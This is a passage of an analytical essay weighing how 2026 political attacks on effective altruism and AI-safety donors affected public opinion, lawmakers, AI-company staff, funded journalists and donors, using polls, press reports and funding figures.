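Suppose the warnings alone would have raised the share of worried Americans from 50 to 68 percent, but the attack on effective altruism persuaded some people to ignore them, so the share reached only 63 percent. An observer would see a 13-point rise and conclude that the attack had failed, although it had lowered the share by five points. These figures are invented, but the published polls don't rule out such a result or its opposite.

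Some critics treated Coxon's resignation as another product of the movement. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had held these fears long before joining the industry and that an organised network had helped publicise his departure. That history corrects the impression that Coxon was a programmer who suddenly became alarmed at work. But even Goertzel thought the fear seemed heartfelt, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. A network can help publicise a message, but it can't make 100 million people interested in it. As Obsolete replied, if a paid campaign could produce such an audience, the AI industry would have a better image.

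Detecting hardening would require asking Democrats and Republicans the same question before and after September. The parties started close together, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats saying in a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. AI was also very unpopular before the September attacks. An NBC News poll found that voters' net opinion of it was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In November 2026 Koltai reported that distrust of AI still crossed party lines. That is some evidence against severe hardening, but distrust could still cross party lines even if a gap of several points had opened.

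Probably few Americans knew enough about effective altruism for its name to influence them. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, estimated in 2022 that between about 3 and 7 percent of American adults had heard of it, depending on how strictly the group judged people's answers. The FTX scandal and the attacks of 2026 must have raised that figure. But the Kochs were much better known in 2014, and the attack on them still had no clear effect on the Senate elections.

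### Lawmakers, staff, grantees and donors

Lawmakers had more reason than voters to pay attention to who funded whom. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices regularly said "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wanted. OpenAI denied funding or directing the group, but the offices had inferred a connection from Brockman's $25 million.

After the midterms, Hashim predicted that members of Congress would fear the industry's super PACs less and that a strong AI law would pass in early 2027. If one did pass, that would suggest that the attack on safety donors had not discredited the cause in Congress, though the Democrats' large majorities would largely explain the vote. The attack had not united conservatives. Earlier in 2026, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, an early critic of Soros, endorsed the same declaration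 on AI policy as Bernie Sanders.

Merve Hickok, who runs a group that works on AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers saw AI safety as something either "to lean into" or to push back against. Officials who think this way may reject a sensible test for dangerous models because of who proposed it. Such damage could be serious without appearing in any poll, because an agency that stops inviting a research group to meetings does not announce it.

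AI companies' own staff were an audience for the attack on industry money. Obsolete argues that OpenAI kept its distance from Leading the Future mainly to avoid upsetting its researchers, who are hard to replace. In June 2026 the company said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. According to Pirate Wires, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an appeal to the White House in July to slow their companies down. Many of them evidently disagreed with what Leading the Future was doing. OpenAI's denials suggest that the connection was hurting it, at least inside the company.

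The Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists at news organisations such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News, drew more criticism than any other grantee. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* complained that donors worried about AI were paying for reporters who then amplified those worries. Tarbell says its journalists are impartial, according to a New York Post article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. The host newsroom's editors decide what to print, so the donors have less control than a company that writes its own press releases. But a donor can influence coverage by increasing the number of reporters on a subject, even if each of them is scrupulous. Newsrooms could meet much of the objection by telling readers who pays for the reporter.

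Judging by the money given, the attacks do not seem to have made donors give less. Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Cohen said Leading the Future "motivated me in particular" to give, which is direct evidence that spending by one side can provoke spending by the other. Some people who gave through Public First Action may have wanted to avoid the treatment Moskovitz received, but donors choose anonymity for many reasons.

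Rising AI fortunes probably matter more than defiance. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* attributed effective altruism's recovery from the FTX scandal to the movement's well-placed investments in AI. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, though not all of that will go to AI safety.

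This new money will make the charge of self-interest harder to answer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan also notes that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A safety group that relies on such gifts will have more to spend when the companies it criticises do well, and could lose income if governments follow its advice to slow them down.
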